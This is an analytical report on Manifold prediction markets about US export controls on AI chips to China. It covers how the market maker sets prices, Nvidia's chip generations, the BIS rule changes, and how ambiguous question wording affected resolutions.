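# Manifold markets on US AI chip export controls to China, 2023–2025

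## How a Manifold price works, and the chip rules it was asked about

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. US export controls require American companies, above all the chip designer Nvidia, to get the government's permission before selling their most powerful AI chips to China. Between 2023 and 2025, Manifold users bet on whether these rules would last, tighten or loosen, and on which chips Chinese companies would be able to buy.

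US policy on chip exports to China is hard to forecast because it kept changing direction. In 2025 alone, the government issued a worldwide chip rule and dropped it four months later. It stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, then let them resume in return for a share of the revenue. It also refused to allow sales of Nvidia's newest generation of chips, then about a month later agreed to allow sales of the best chip from the previous generation. A forecaster who always bet on the status quo would have done well in most months but very badly when the policy changed. Past practice was also a poor guide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, had usually worked through long written rules, whereas several of the 2025 decisions came out of President Trump's trade talks with China.

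### From a bet to a probability

Every yes-or-no question on Manifold shows a price between 0% and 100%, which readers take as the probability of YES. Traders pay in mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question ends YES and nothing if it ends NO; a NO share does the reverse. If a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance and YES is priced at 30%, they expect to gain about Ṁ0.20 on each YES share, so they have a reason to buy. Buying YES pushes the price up.

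Most Manifold questions have too few traders to match buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does, so a program called an automated market maker takes the other side of the trade. It holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sets the price from the balance between them. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, all new yes-or-no questions have used the current method since 15 March 2022, so it applies to every chip question discussed here. Its advantage over the older betting-pool system is that buyers know their payout when they buy. If the answer is YES, 100 YES shares return Ṁ100, whatever anyone bets later.

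Suppose a trader spends Ṁ20 on YES in a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, with the price at 50%. The market maker first turns the Ṁ20 into 20 YES and 20 NO shares, so the pool holds 120 of each. It can always do this because one YES and one NO share together are worth exactly one unit of money, whichever way the question ends, as explained in a comment in docs.rs' *prediction_market*, an independent implementation of the method. The market maker then gives the trader YES shares until the number of YES shares in the pool times the number of NO shares returns to 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 120 NO shares in the pool, that leaves 83.3 YES shares, so the trader gets 36.7, at an average cost of about Ṁ0.55.

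The new price is the number of NO shares divided by all the shares in the pool: 120 ÷ 203.3, or about 59%.

The same Ṁ20 moves the price much less in a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO. The NO pile grows to 1,020, the YES pile shrinks to 980.4, and the price rises from 50% to only about 51%. Moving the price by a given amount takes ten times as much mana in a pool ten times as deep, so pushing it from 50% to 90% takes Ṁ200 in the small pool and Ṁ2,000 in the large one.

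Most of the chip questions had fewer than 35 traders, and in a shallow pool one keen trader can set the price. Others can correct it with little mana, but they also have little to gain by doing so. A trader who knew the answer was YES and pushed the price in the small pool from 50% to 90% would make a profit of only about Ṁ67.

The constant product is a special case, for questions that open at 50%. Manifold's general formula holds a weighted geometric mean constant, YES^p × NO^(1−p), where p is the opening probability that the question's creator chooses. If the creator opens at 20% with the same 100 and 100 shares, a Ṁ20 purchase of YES takes the price to about 38%. (All these figures leave out fees, and also limit orders, the standing offers from other traders that can absorb part of a purchase.)

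Many of the old prices survive only on stored copies of question pages. Below, a "recorded price" means a price on one of those copies. Some copies show prices much older than the copy itself, so the date of a copy is not necessarily the date of its price.

### Resolution and scoring

The user who creates a Manifold question writes its criteria at the start and usually resolves it later as YES, NO or N/A. N/A cancels the question and returns the traders' mana. Strictly, then, a price is an estimate of the chance that the creator will resolve the question YES, which can differ from the chance that the event happens.

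With export controls, the two can easily differ. If a market is about whether the US will "ban" a chip, its creator could defend resolving it YES or NO, because BIS seldom bans anything outright. Instead, it requires companies to get a government licence to export the product, which works as a ban if BIS refuses the licences. It can also be unclear what counts as "allowing" sales, because a president's announcement, a published rule, a signed licence and a delivery of chips can be months apart.

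Forecasters commonly compare prices with outcomes using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest estimate. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The second term comes from luck. For an event with a 20% chance, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average (0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does). Luck averages out over thousands of questions, but there are only a handful of chip questions, so one surprise can outweigh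 all the other results.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia releases its data-centre chips in generations. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell, which came next. Since 2022 Nvidia has also made weaker versions for China, each just within the US export limits in force at the time.

The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with a slower link to neighbouring chips. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), describes the change as a cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which fits the A800. The link matters because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips. Each chip still calculated at full speed, though, and the H800 was good enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its language model.

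Nvidia reduced processing power further with the H20, an H100 with fewer processing cores but very fast memory. It suits inference (running a finished model for its users) better than training.

The H200, despite its similar name, is a far stronger chip than the H20. It has the full computing power of the H100 and more memory. It performs nearly seven times as many operations a second as the H20 in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI work, about 1,980 trillion against 296 trillion. The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller, at 4.8 terabytes a second against 4. Allowing sales of the H200 was therefore a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20.

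Blackwell ranks above both. Nvidia planned a version for China, the B30A, with about half the computing power of a B300. It would probably still have been somewhat more powerful than the H200.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, sets out most of the steps up to September 2025.

- In October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for China, and the A100 and H100 fell under them. Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 in response.
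- In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It now judged chips by their total processing performance and by how densely they packed it, so a slower link no longer helped, and the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.
- On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set limits on AI chip exports worldwide and on exports of the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries could buy under licence, up to a cap on total computing power. China, Russia and North Korea were among those whose applications BIS would presumptively deny.
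- In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.
- On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding it.
- In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had assured it that licences for the H20 would come.
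- In August 2025 the licences followed, with a condition: the government would receive 15% of the proceeds from the H20 and from the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.
- In November 2025 Trump refused to let China buy Blackwell chips.
- On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government.
- On 13 January 2026 BIS put the H200 decision into a rule. As AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it, BIS would now review applications individually, subject to security conditions.

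Some dates in this record conflict, and in those cases a question's wording can decide the result. The Congressional Research Service's table of chips dates the H20 restriction to May 2025 and the licence to July. Its main text, however, puts the approval in August, and the Nvidia filing it cites for the restriction dates from April. If a question about the approval closed on 31 July, the choice between the July and August dates could decide its result.

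BIS also tightened some controls while loosening others. On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main home-grown alternative, would violate US export controls. Later in May it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it withdrew that requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. Whether controls "tightened" between May and July depends on which of these actions one counts.

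The Congressional Research Service raised two legal objections to the revenue share. The Constitution bans export taxes, and a statute forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences. For the H200, the government used a tariff instead. AsiaOne reports that the chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, face a 25% tariff when they enter the United States before going on to China. An import tariff looks like a way around both objections, although "25% of sales" then describes only loosely what the government collects.

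### What has reached China since

Chinese firms needed more than US permission to obtain the H200. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy the chip, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

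By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It had discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025, and the next month it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 it seemed ready to relax its position slightly. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training models, and that self-sufficiency was still the goal.

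They relented slightly that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared them for up to 100,000 each. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, and allowed them to ship it to Hong Kong. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

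On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also reported the halt. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. It is also unclear how the sales figure fits with the Hong Kong stockpile. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so that quarter's sales must exclude most of the stockpile.

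Meanwhile, political pressure in Washington ran counter to the H200 decision. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the smuggling of the company's chips into China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

BIS had already tightened controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, wherever they are, that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. In July Kessler had told Congress that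 the diffusion rule was not worth replacing. The new rule has no worldwide tiers, but it shares one of the diffusion rule's aims, which was to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they could not import.

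## Questions on whether the rules would last or tighten

The AI diffusion rule was about a week old when Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and chip makers wanted it repealed. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* covered his first six months, "through July 2025". The market would resolve YES if the administration kept the rule's core elements and made only minor changes, and NO if the administration removed major parts of the rule, substantially weakened its scope or enforcement, or replaced it with a fundamentally different framework.

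NO on this question meant a reversal, whereas on most questions about policy changes it means that nothing happened. A harsher replacement could also have counted as NO, so the price was never the chance that chip controls would loosen. The question also had little to do with direct sales to China, because the 2022 and 2023 controls already covered those and stayed in force after the diffusion rule ended.

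### The two prices for the diffusion rule

The earlier recorded price is 66%, from an undated copy of the Manifold page that shows six traders and Ṁ484 of trading. The copy almost certainly predates 13 May, when BIS announced the rescission, because after that anyone could have bought NO at about Ṁ0.34 a share and waited to collect Ṁ1. The page also lists what appears to be the size of the pool, Ṁ1,000. If the question opened at 50%, about Ṁ390 of YES purchases would have raised the price to 66%, and a single trader could have made them all.

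The later copy, from about 2 August 2025, the day the question resolved NO, shows a price of 3% and 14 traders. That was more than eleven weeks after the rescission, so the 3% was not a forecast. Moving the price from 66% to 3% in a pool of Ṁ1,000 takes about Ṁ5,000 of NO purchases, and total trading rose by Ṁ5,118 between the two copies, so nearly all the later money went on NO. It is unknown how much of that money came before 13 May, so the copies don't show whether traders expected the rescission.

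The creator resolved the market NO, reasoning that BIS had rescinded the rule in May and had not replaced it with anything similar. Announcing a rescission does not remove a rule from the regulations, however, and BIS had still not completed the formal rescission by autumn 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND. A commenter on the Manifold page had already argued that not enforcing the rule at all counted as materially reducing its enforcement, whatever the government planned to put in its place. That seems right, since the criteria mention enforcement as well as scope.

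In May 2025, a replacement for the diffusion rule still seemed quite possible. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered AI chips, cloud computing and model weights. For a YES, broad new controls had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025, and controls aimed at a single country did not count. The crowd put the chance at about 55% on 9 May, four days before BIS announced the rescission, and at 10% in December. The final forecast was 5%, and no such controls arrived. A broad new rule from Trump could also have produced a YES, so the 55% does not mean that the crowd expected the diffusion rule to survive.

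### Licences for all of TSMC's AI chip sales to China

Another Manifold question, *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*, was about whether the rules would tighten. TSMC makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia and Chinese firms. The question's starting point was the rules of early 2025, under which TSMC needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies unless they used a packaging firm that the US had approved. (Packaging encloses a finished chip and connects it to external circuits.) PhoneArena's *TSMC stops shipping powerful GPU chips to China* (2025) dates that restriction to 31 January 2025.

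The question would resolve YES if, before the end of 2025, the US required a licence "with no presumption of approval" for all of TSMC's advanced AI chip sales to China, or imposed "a similar level of export controls". In practice, the US would have had to close the packaging route.

| Copy of the question page | Traders | Mana traded | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, stored 20 April 2025 | 4 | Ṁ135 | 54% |
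| Manifold, stored 22 April 2025 | 12 | Ṁ426 | 60% |
| Manifold, date unknown | 24 | Ṁ1,937 | 30% |
| Manifold, date unknown | 24 | Ṁ2,387 | 20% |
| Manifold, stored February 2026 | 28 | about Ṁ6,200 | 3% |

The amount traded can only rise, so it shows the order of the copies even where dates are missing. The high prices come from the month the government restricted the H20. The question's background also mentions a recent scandal in which $500 million of TSMC's AI chips reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The copies showing 30% and 20% list a related question that names the B30A, and Nvidia's plans for that chip became public only in August 2025. Both prices therefore date from the last months of the year and look rather high for a measure the government had given no clear sign of preparing.

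The February 2026 copy shows no resolution, and none has been found elsewhere. Manifold, rather than the user who wrote the question, was responsible for resolving it. The answer is probably NO, because no known US action in 2025 clearly met the test.

The wording would have made some outcomes hard to judge. The title used the word "bans", but the test was much weaker, since a licence with no presumption of approval may still be fairly easy to get. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that American suppliers sometimes received licences to sell chips to China. The H200 rule of January 2026 also uses case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes that change as reopening a path to sales. If BIS had applied the same kind of review to all of TSMC's AI chips for China, the "ban" question could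 have resolved YES.

The phrase "a similar level of export controls" was even less precise. The Decoder reported that in November 2024, following a US order, TSMC told Chinese chip designers it would stop supplying AI and graphics chips made with its 7-nanometre process or anything more advanced. A trader could argue that a similar level of control already existed when the question opened, although the question presumably meant a new measure.

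The US tightened one control on TSMC in 2025 by ending the company's authorisation to ship essential equipment freely to its main Chinese plant, as Fortune (2025) reported in September. The plant makes older kinds of chip, and the change did not affect which AI chips TSMC could sell to Chinese customers. It therefore should not have counted, but a trader who saw only the headline might have thought it did.

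### The Chip Security Act

Congress could also have tightened the rules. The Chip Security Act would make companies such as Nvidia build location checks into AI chips before exporting them, to make smuggling to China easier to detect. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version on 9 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed on 15 May. Manifold's *Chip Security Act becomes law in 2025* would resolve YES if the bill's provisions became law before 31 December, on their own or inside another bill, such as the annual defence authorisation act. The second route mattered because Congress passes a defence act every year and most stand-alone bills fail.

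The recorded price of 42% comes from two traders who had bet Ṁ16 between them. A later copy of the Manifold page suggests that the pool held only Ṁ100. In a pool that size, Ṁ16 of NO purchases moves a question that opens at 50% to about 43%. The 42% was probably a default starting price moved by one or two small bets, and it is almost no evidence of the bill's chances.

The question resolved NO on 1 January 2026, after seven traders had exchanged Ṁ806. One bought Ṁ90 of NO, commenting that it looked likely to resolve that way.

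In Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*, which had three traders, the probability that the US would enact location checks for exported chips before 2028 was 34%. Checks enacted by then would count even if enforcement started later.

### Whether the US had "enacted" controls on AI software

A clause like that would have helped Manifold's *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025. The question has no resolution criteria of its own. It links to a question of the same name on Metaculus, where users submit probabilities instead of betting, and repeats some background from May 2023. The background mistakenly states that US law "does have" export controls on generative AI services, but the next sentence makes clear that the writer meant the opposite.

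The recorded price is 80%, with 19 traders. Copies of the Manifold market saved on 12 and 26 July 2025 show the same price and the same Ṁ871 of trading, so the price may be much older than either copy. There is no known resolution.

The diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but sources disagree on whether it took effect. According to RAND's forecasting platform, it took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due by 15 May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the second Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The two organizations seem to mean different things by "took effect". The rule had legal force from January, but BIS dropped it before companies had to comply.

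The case for YES on timing is good. The deadline was "before 2026", and the title did not require the controls to last, so withdrawing the rule in May would not undo a YES resolution justified in January. The RAND Forecasting Initiative took this approach in a later question on frontier AI, which counts a published rule from its effective date even if enforcement comes later. The Manifold question's background also presents the October 2022 chip controls as the model for software controls. Those were agency rules, which supports counting an agency rule here even though Congress did not enact it.

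The word "software" is a bigger problem. BIS put model weights in a new export category, 4E091, where the E stands for technology; software categories use D. The background was also about selling services such as document writing and image generation to companies abroad. A foreign customer can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights, so a licence requirement for weights doesn't affect most of that business.

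YES still looks slightly easier to defend, because the word "software" ordinarily covers a language model's weights. But a resolver could defend NO on the grounds that the compliance date never arrived.

Metaculus forecasters also seem to have been unsure whether the rule counted. Their forecast was 75% in December 2024, before the rule existed, and still 65% in September 2025. It should have been close to 100% if they agreed that the rule counted, and well below 65% if they agreed that it didn't, since less than four months remained and the administration had just dropped the only such control. The figure makes more sense as a guess about how Metaculus would interpret "enact", though some of the forecasts behind it may have been out of date.

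Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* has a later deadline, 2028, and criteria that are easier to meet. The US only has to create a policy to control exports of frontier models, defined by their general capabilities or the computing power used to train them. In a comment, one user quoted the diffusion rule's passage on model weights and argued that the question should resolve YES.

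On a plain reading that user was right, but the price hardly moved. The question was at 75% on 9 January 2025, just before the rule, according to the sidebar of Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*. Copies of Manifold show it still at 75% on 17 January, just after the rule, and at 77% in July, two months after the rescission. The question had 23 traders and only Ṁ512 of trading. Either few people were watching, or they doubted that the creator would accept the rule.

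The government did restrict access to AI models in June 2026, too late for the question that closed in 2025. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter temporarily imposing export controls on its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is a second reason for the 2028 question to resolve YES, and a stronger one than a rule whose compliance date never came. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, which asked whether something similar would happen again in 2026, stood at 52% with 23 traders. Its creator, aware that other restrictions already existed, defined what would count as a "qualifying action".

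### Questions from 2023 and 2024

Earlier questions on the chip rules are scarce. In early 2024, Manifold sponsored a post by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The post, *Five Betting Markets for 2024 + London Meetup Monday*, proposed five markets for the year, none of them about US chip rules. Four concerned purges in the Chinese leadership, theft of AI model weights, military casualties and the US presidential debates.

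The fifth market, which came closest, was about whether a 5-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would go into production in a Huawei device in 2024. ChinaTalk opened it at 65%, the writer's own estimate before anyone had traded, partly because SMIC still had manufacturing equipment bought in earlier years. The market was thus an indirect test of whether US controls on chipmaking equipment were working.

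The main tightening of those years came in October 2023, when BIS extended its licence requirements to the A800 and H800. No known Manifold question covered that decision, but one on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, did. *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* concerned the A800 and followed press reports in June that the government was considering a restriction. The question counted a new rule from the date the rule took effect, so one published in October could still have missed the deadline.

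Metaculus' *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* (2023) had several deadlines, including 2024, at 5%, and 2026, at 40%. The nearest Manifold equivalent, *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China*, has a deadline of 1 April 2027 and a recorded price of 24%, with 33 traders. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Its creator first attributed the restrictions to the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and later corrected the description to the BIS export controls.

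When a trader asked what "top GPUs" meant, the creator offered three definitions and admitted that the question should have been more precise. The creator had originally meant something closer to "all GPUs" that the controls then restricted, but now leaned towards Nvidia's best chip for training AI models, or one very close to it. At the time that was the H100, and the A100 and A800 were too weak to count. By the time Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, Nvidia's best chips were Blackwells, so H200 sales would probably not lead to a YES under the newer definition, though they might under the original one.

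## Questions on which Nvidia chips China could buy

A headline that Nvidia can "sell to China" may mean that the US government has decided to allow exports of a chip, that BIS has licensed a particular sale, that Nvidia has delivered the chips, or that the Chinese government has let its companies buy them. These events can be months apart, so two questions about the same chip can have different answers on the same day.

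H200 deliveries took most of a year. A day after Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025, Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that regulators in Beijing were discussing how to permit only limited access. By mid-March 2026, Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers and orders from many of them, but was only then restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had been shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong combined (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing let some chips in that August, case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

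After Trump's decisions, "allowed" meant that BIS was willing to grant licences for the H20 and the H200. Nvidia still needed a licence to ship either chip to China.

| Manifold question | What YES requires | Recorded prices |
|---|---|---|
| H20 blocked on 31 August 2025 | A legal prohibition, with no licence in force | 20%, then 10% |
| B200 before the end of 2025 | US permission | 8% |
| Any Blackwell chip before May 2026 | US permission for direct sales | 35%, then 44% and 47%, then 11% |
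| B30A by 2027 | US permission | 56% |
| "Top GPUs" by 1 April 2027 | Nvidia starts selling them | 22%, later 24% |
| US and China "AI partners" in 2026 | The US removes its controls, or a joint language model | 16% |

A question on whether the US would permit H200 sales "before the end of 2025" could have ended in a dispute over what counts as permission. Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, but BIS did not publish the rule until January 2026.

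The questions on the H20, the B200, Blackwell and the B30A depended only on US decisions, although Beijing became the main obstacle to sales. The "top GPUs" question requires actual sales, so Beijing could prevent a YES by stopping Chinese companies from buying. A question on another platform counted only physical deliveries of the H200 before 2027, not approvals or orders. In May 2026, when no H200s had arrived, Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026) identified Chinese resistance as the main cause of the delay but still forecast a YES.

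### The H20 at the end of August 2025

Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* opened after Nvidia said in mid-July that it would get its licences. The market would resolve YES if Nvidia was "legally prohibited" from exporting the H20 to China on 31 August 2025, and NO if it was not or if "any licenses for export to China" were in effect that day.

The clause about licences made the question much clearer, because one valid licence was enough for a NO resolution. Without the clause, a trader could have argued that the H20 remained prohibited, since unlicensed exports to any customer were still illegal.

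The earlier recorded probability is 20%, with 15 traders, and a later copy of the Manifold page shows 10%, with 19 traders. Neither figure is dated. A probability of 20% was reasonable in late July, when the government had promised licences but issued none. BIS then issued the first H20 licences in August, and a spokesperson confirmed this to the Financial Times, according to heise's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*. Even 10% looks too high after that, because the question could then resolve YES only if the government cancelled or suspended every licence before the end of the month.

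Correcting the price would have earned a trader little. Only Ṁ92 was traded between the two copies. A fall from 20% to 10% takes Ṁ100 of NO purchases in a pool that opened with 100 shares of each kind, so the pool was probably about that size. Pushing the price from 10% to 1% would have taken another Ṁ695 and earned about Ṁ23.

Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter that ended in July, according to Paoli's *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (2025). That quarter ended before BIS issued any licences, so the figure doesn't show whether Nvidia delivered chips in August. But as of 28 August, Nvidia had shipped no H20s to China since the April restriction, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes H20 sales to China from forecast amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2025).

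Part of the reason was that Chinese authorities had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause H20 purchases during a national security review, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia sees chances of bringing Blackwell AI chips to China* (2025). Sales remained tiny in the following quarter, at about $50 million, according to Stocktwits' *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. That is less than 1% of the $5.5 billion charge Nvidia had announced in April.

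Nvidia was selling no H20s to China, so someone who read only the title could have expected a YES. Under the criteria, the answer should be NO. The market's resolution is not known.

### Two questions about Blackwell

Two questions were about Blackwell chips. One was about whether the US would permit China to buy the B200 before the end of 2025. The other was about whether Nvidia would be allowed to sell Blackwell chips, such as the B30A or B300, directly to China before May 2026. Neither question's page has been found. Their titles and prices come from the lists of related questions that Manifold shows beside other markets, so any detailed criteria are unknown.

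The B200 question was at 8% on all three Manifold copies that list it. The broader question was at 35% on the earliest copy. On the two later copies, it was at 47% in the list beside the TSMC question and at 44% on another copy of the same page. It is unclear which of those two came first.

A large gap between the questions made sense because the broader one allowed four more months and also covered the B30A, a weakened Blackwell. Letting China buy that chip would have been a much smaller concession than letting it buy a B200.

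News in the autumn of 2025 went against both. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met at the end of October without discussing Blackwell, and Nvidia had not applied for a licence to sell it, according to Fortune (2025). Concern about Blackwell sales had also helped motivate a bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. An earlier version of the bill had passed the Senate.

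In an interview soon afterwards, Trump said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", as quoted in 3dtested's *Trump says no Blackwell chips to be sold to China*. That could still have allowed sales of the B30A. The government then told federal agencies that it would not permit those either, according to a report by The Information summarised in OODA Loop's *U.S. won’t permit Nvidia to sell scaled-down AI chip to China*. Nvidia, which had already given samples to several Chinese customers, began changing the design in the hope that the government would reconsider.

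The 35%, 44% and 47% prices all date from the last months of 2025, but they could come from before or after the refusals. A price of 47% would have been slightly optimistic but defensible in September or October, since Nvidia itself saw a chance of approval. It would have been hard to justify in mid-November. In December it might have reflected new hope after the H200 decision. The B200 price is even less informative because it stayed at 8% while the broader question moved by 12 points, which suggests that nobody was trading it.

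The list of related questions on Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100*, from the same period, shows the broader Blackwell question at 47% and a question on whether Nvidia would be allowed to sell the B30A "by 2027" at 56%. If "by 2027" means before that year begins, the second question allowed eight more months. Assuming nearly all the 47% came from the B30A, the prices imply a 17% chance of approval in those eight months if none had come by May (9 points out of the remaining 53). That is low compared with 47% for the preceding months. Traders may have expected Trump to decide early or not at all, but it is at least as likely that few people compared the two prices.

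By the copy stored in February 2026, Manifold had the broader question at 11%, and the B200 question had dropped off the list.

Neither question has a known resolution. The B200 question should have resolved NO, because Trump refused Blackwell sales in November and the December decision covered only the H200. The other probably should have resolved NO too, because Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, which ran to 14 March 2026, resolved No, and there is no sign of an approval in the seven weeks that remained after that.

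The RTX Pro 6000D was also a Blackwell chip, and Beijing, not Washington, stopped its sale in September 2025. A literal reading of the title could therefore have justified a YES on the day the question opened. The examples in the title suggest that the creator meant the larger data-centre chips, and a price below 50% suggests that most traders read it that way.

### Whether an H200 is a "top GPU"

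The H200 decision complicated Manifold's question *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China*, which runs until 1 April 2027. Nvidia has since sold H200s to Chinese customers, so the answer depends on which of the creator's three definitions applies.

- **A typical chip for training leading models.** This definition covers Nvidia chips that companies outside the export controls commonly use to train the most advanced models. The H200 has a reasonable case, but it gets weaker as leading developers move to Blackwell and later chips.
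- **Nvidia's best chip, or one very near it "in all axes of performance".** The H200 fails this definition, which the creator preferred. Like the A100, which the creator ruled out, it is at least one generation behind the best chip.
- **"All GPUs that would be currently restricted by export controls".** If selling any such chip is enough, H200 sales mean YES. If Nvidia has to be selling all of them, they mean NO, because Blackwell is still off limits.

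The resolution criteria are also ambiguous, because they require Nvidia to begin selling its top GPUs to China "as they were before the 2022 export controls". The phrase probably refers to the chips rather than the terms of sale, since the creator's comments are all about which chips count. If it did refer to the terms, no H200 sale would count, because before the controls Nvidia needed no licence and the government took no 25% share.

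The question is therefore more likely to resolve NO, but a YES based on the H200 would not be absurd. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had decided to stop shipping. That decision does not settle the question, because the criteria only require Nvidia to begin shipping.

The price hardly moved in response to any of this. One copy of Manifold's page on Chinese GPUs shows the 2027 question at 22% and an otherwise identical question with a deadline of 1 April 2025 at 9%. That copy probably predates the earlier deadline, and so also the H20 restriction. The 2027 question was at 24% in late 2025 and still at 24% in two copies from spring 2026, the first showing 32 traders and the later one 33. The pool appears to hold about Ṁ1,100. If the question opened at 50%, about Ṁ35 of YES purchases would be enough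 to raise the price from 22% to 24%.

Most likely, few people were watching the market. Traders may instead have decided that none of the news affected the creator's preferred definition, since the H20 was never a top GPU and the H200 no longer was by December 2025. But that would not explain why the price did not fall after the refusal of Blackwell sales, which did bear on that definition.

### Decisions with no known question

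Manifold seems to have had no question on several of the decisions that mattered most to Nvidia's sales in China.

The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the clearest case. The lists of related questions in the Manifold copies stored on 20 and 22 April don't mention the H20. Each list has only about ten entries, so this is weak evidence, but no earlier H20 question has turned up elsewhere. Investors seem to have been surprised, since Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading when the company disclosed the restriction (Fortune, 2025).

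Nobody on Manifold is known to have bet on the government's July reversal before it happened, either. The H20 question opened only after Nvidia's announcement, so its 20% was the estimated chance that the promised licences would not be issued or would not last.

No known question covered the 15% revenue share in August. Fortune (2025) called the offer "unprecedented", so a question about it would have been hard to think of in advance. It would also have been hard to resolve. In late August Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it, so a question on whether the US would "impose" a revenue share could have been resolved as either yes or no. A question on whether the US would extend revenue sharing to other products might have been more useful, because Treasury Secretary Scott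 Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

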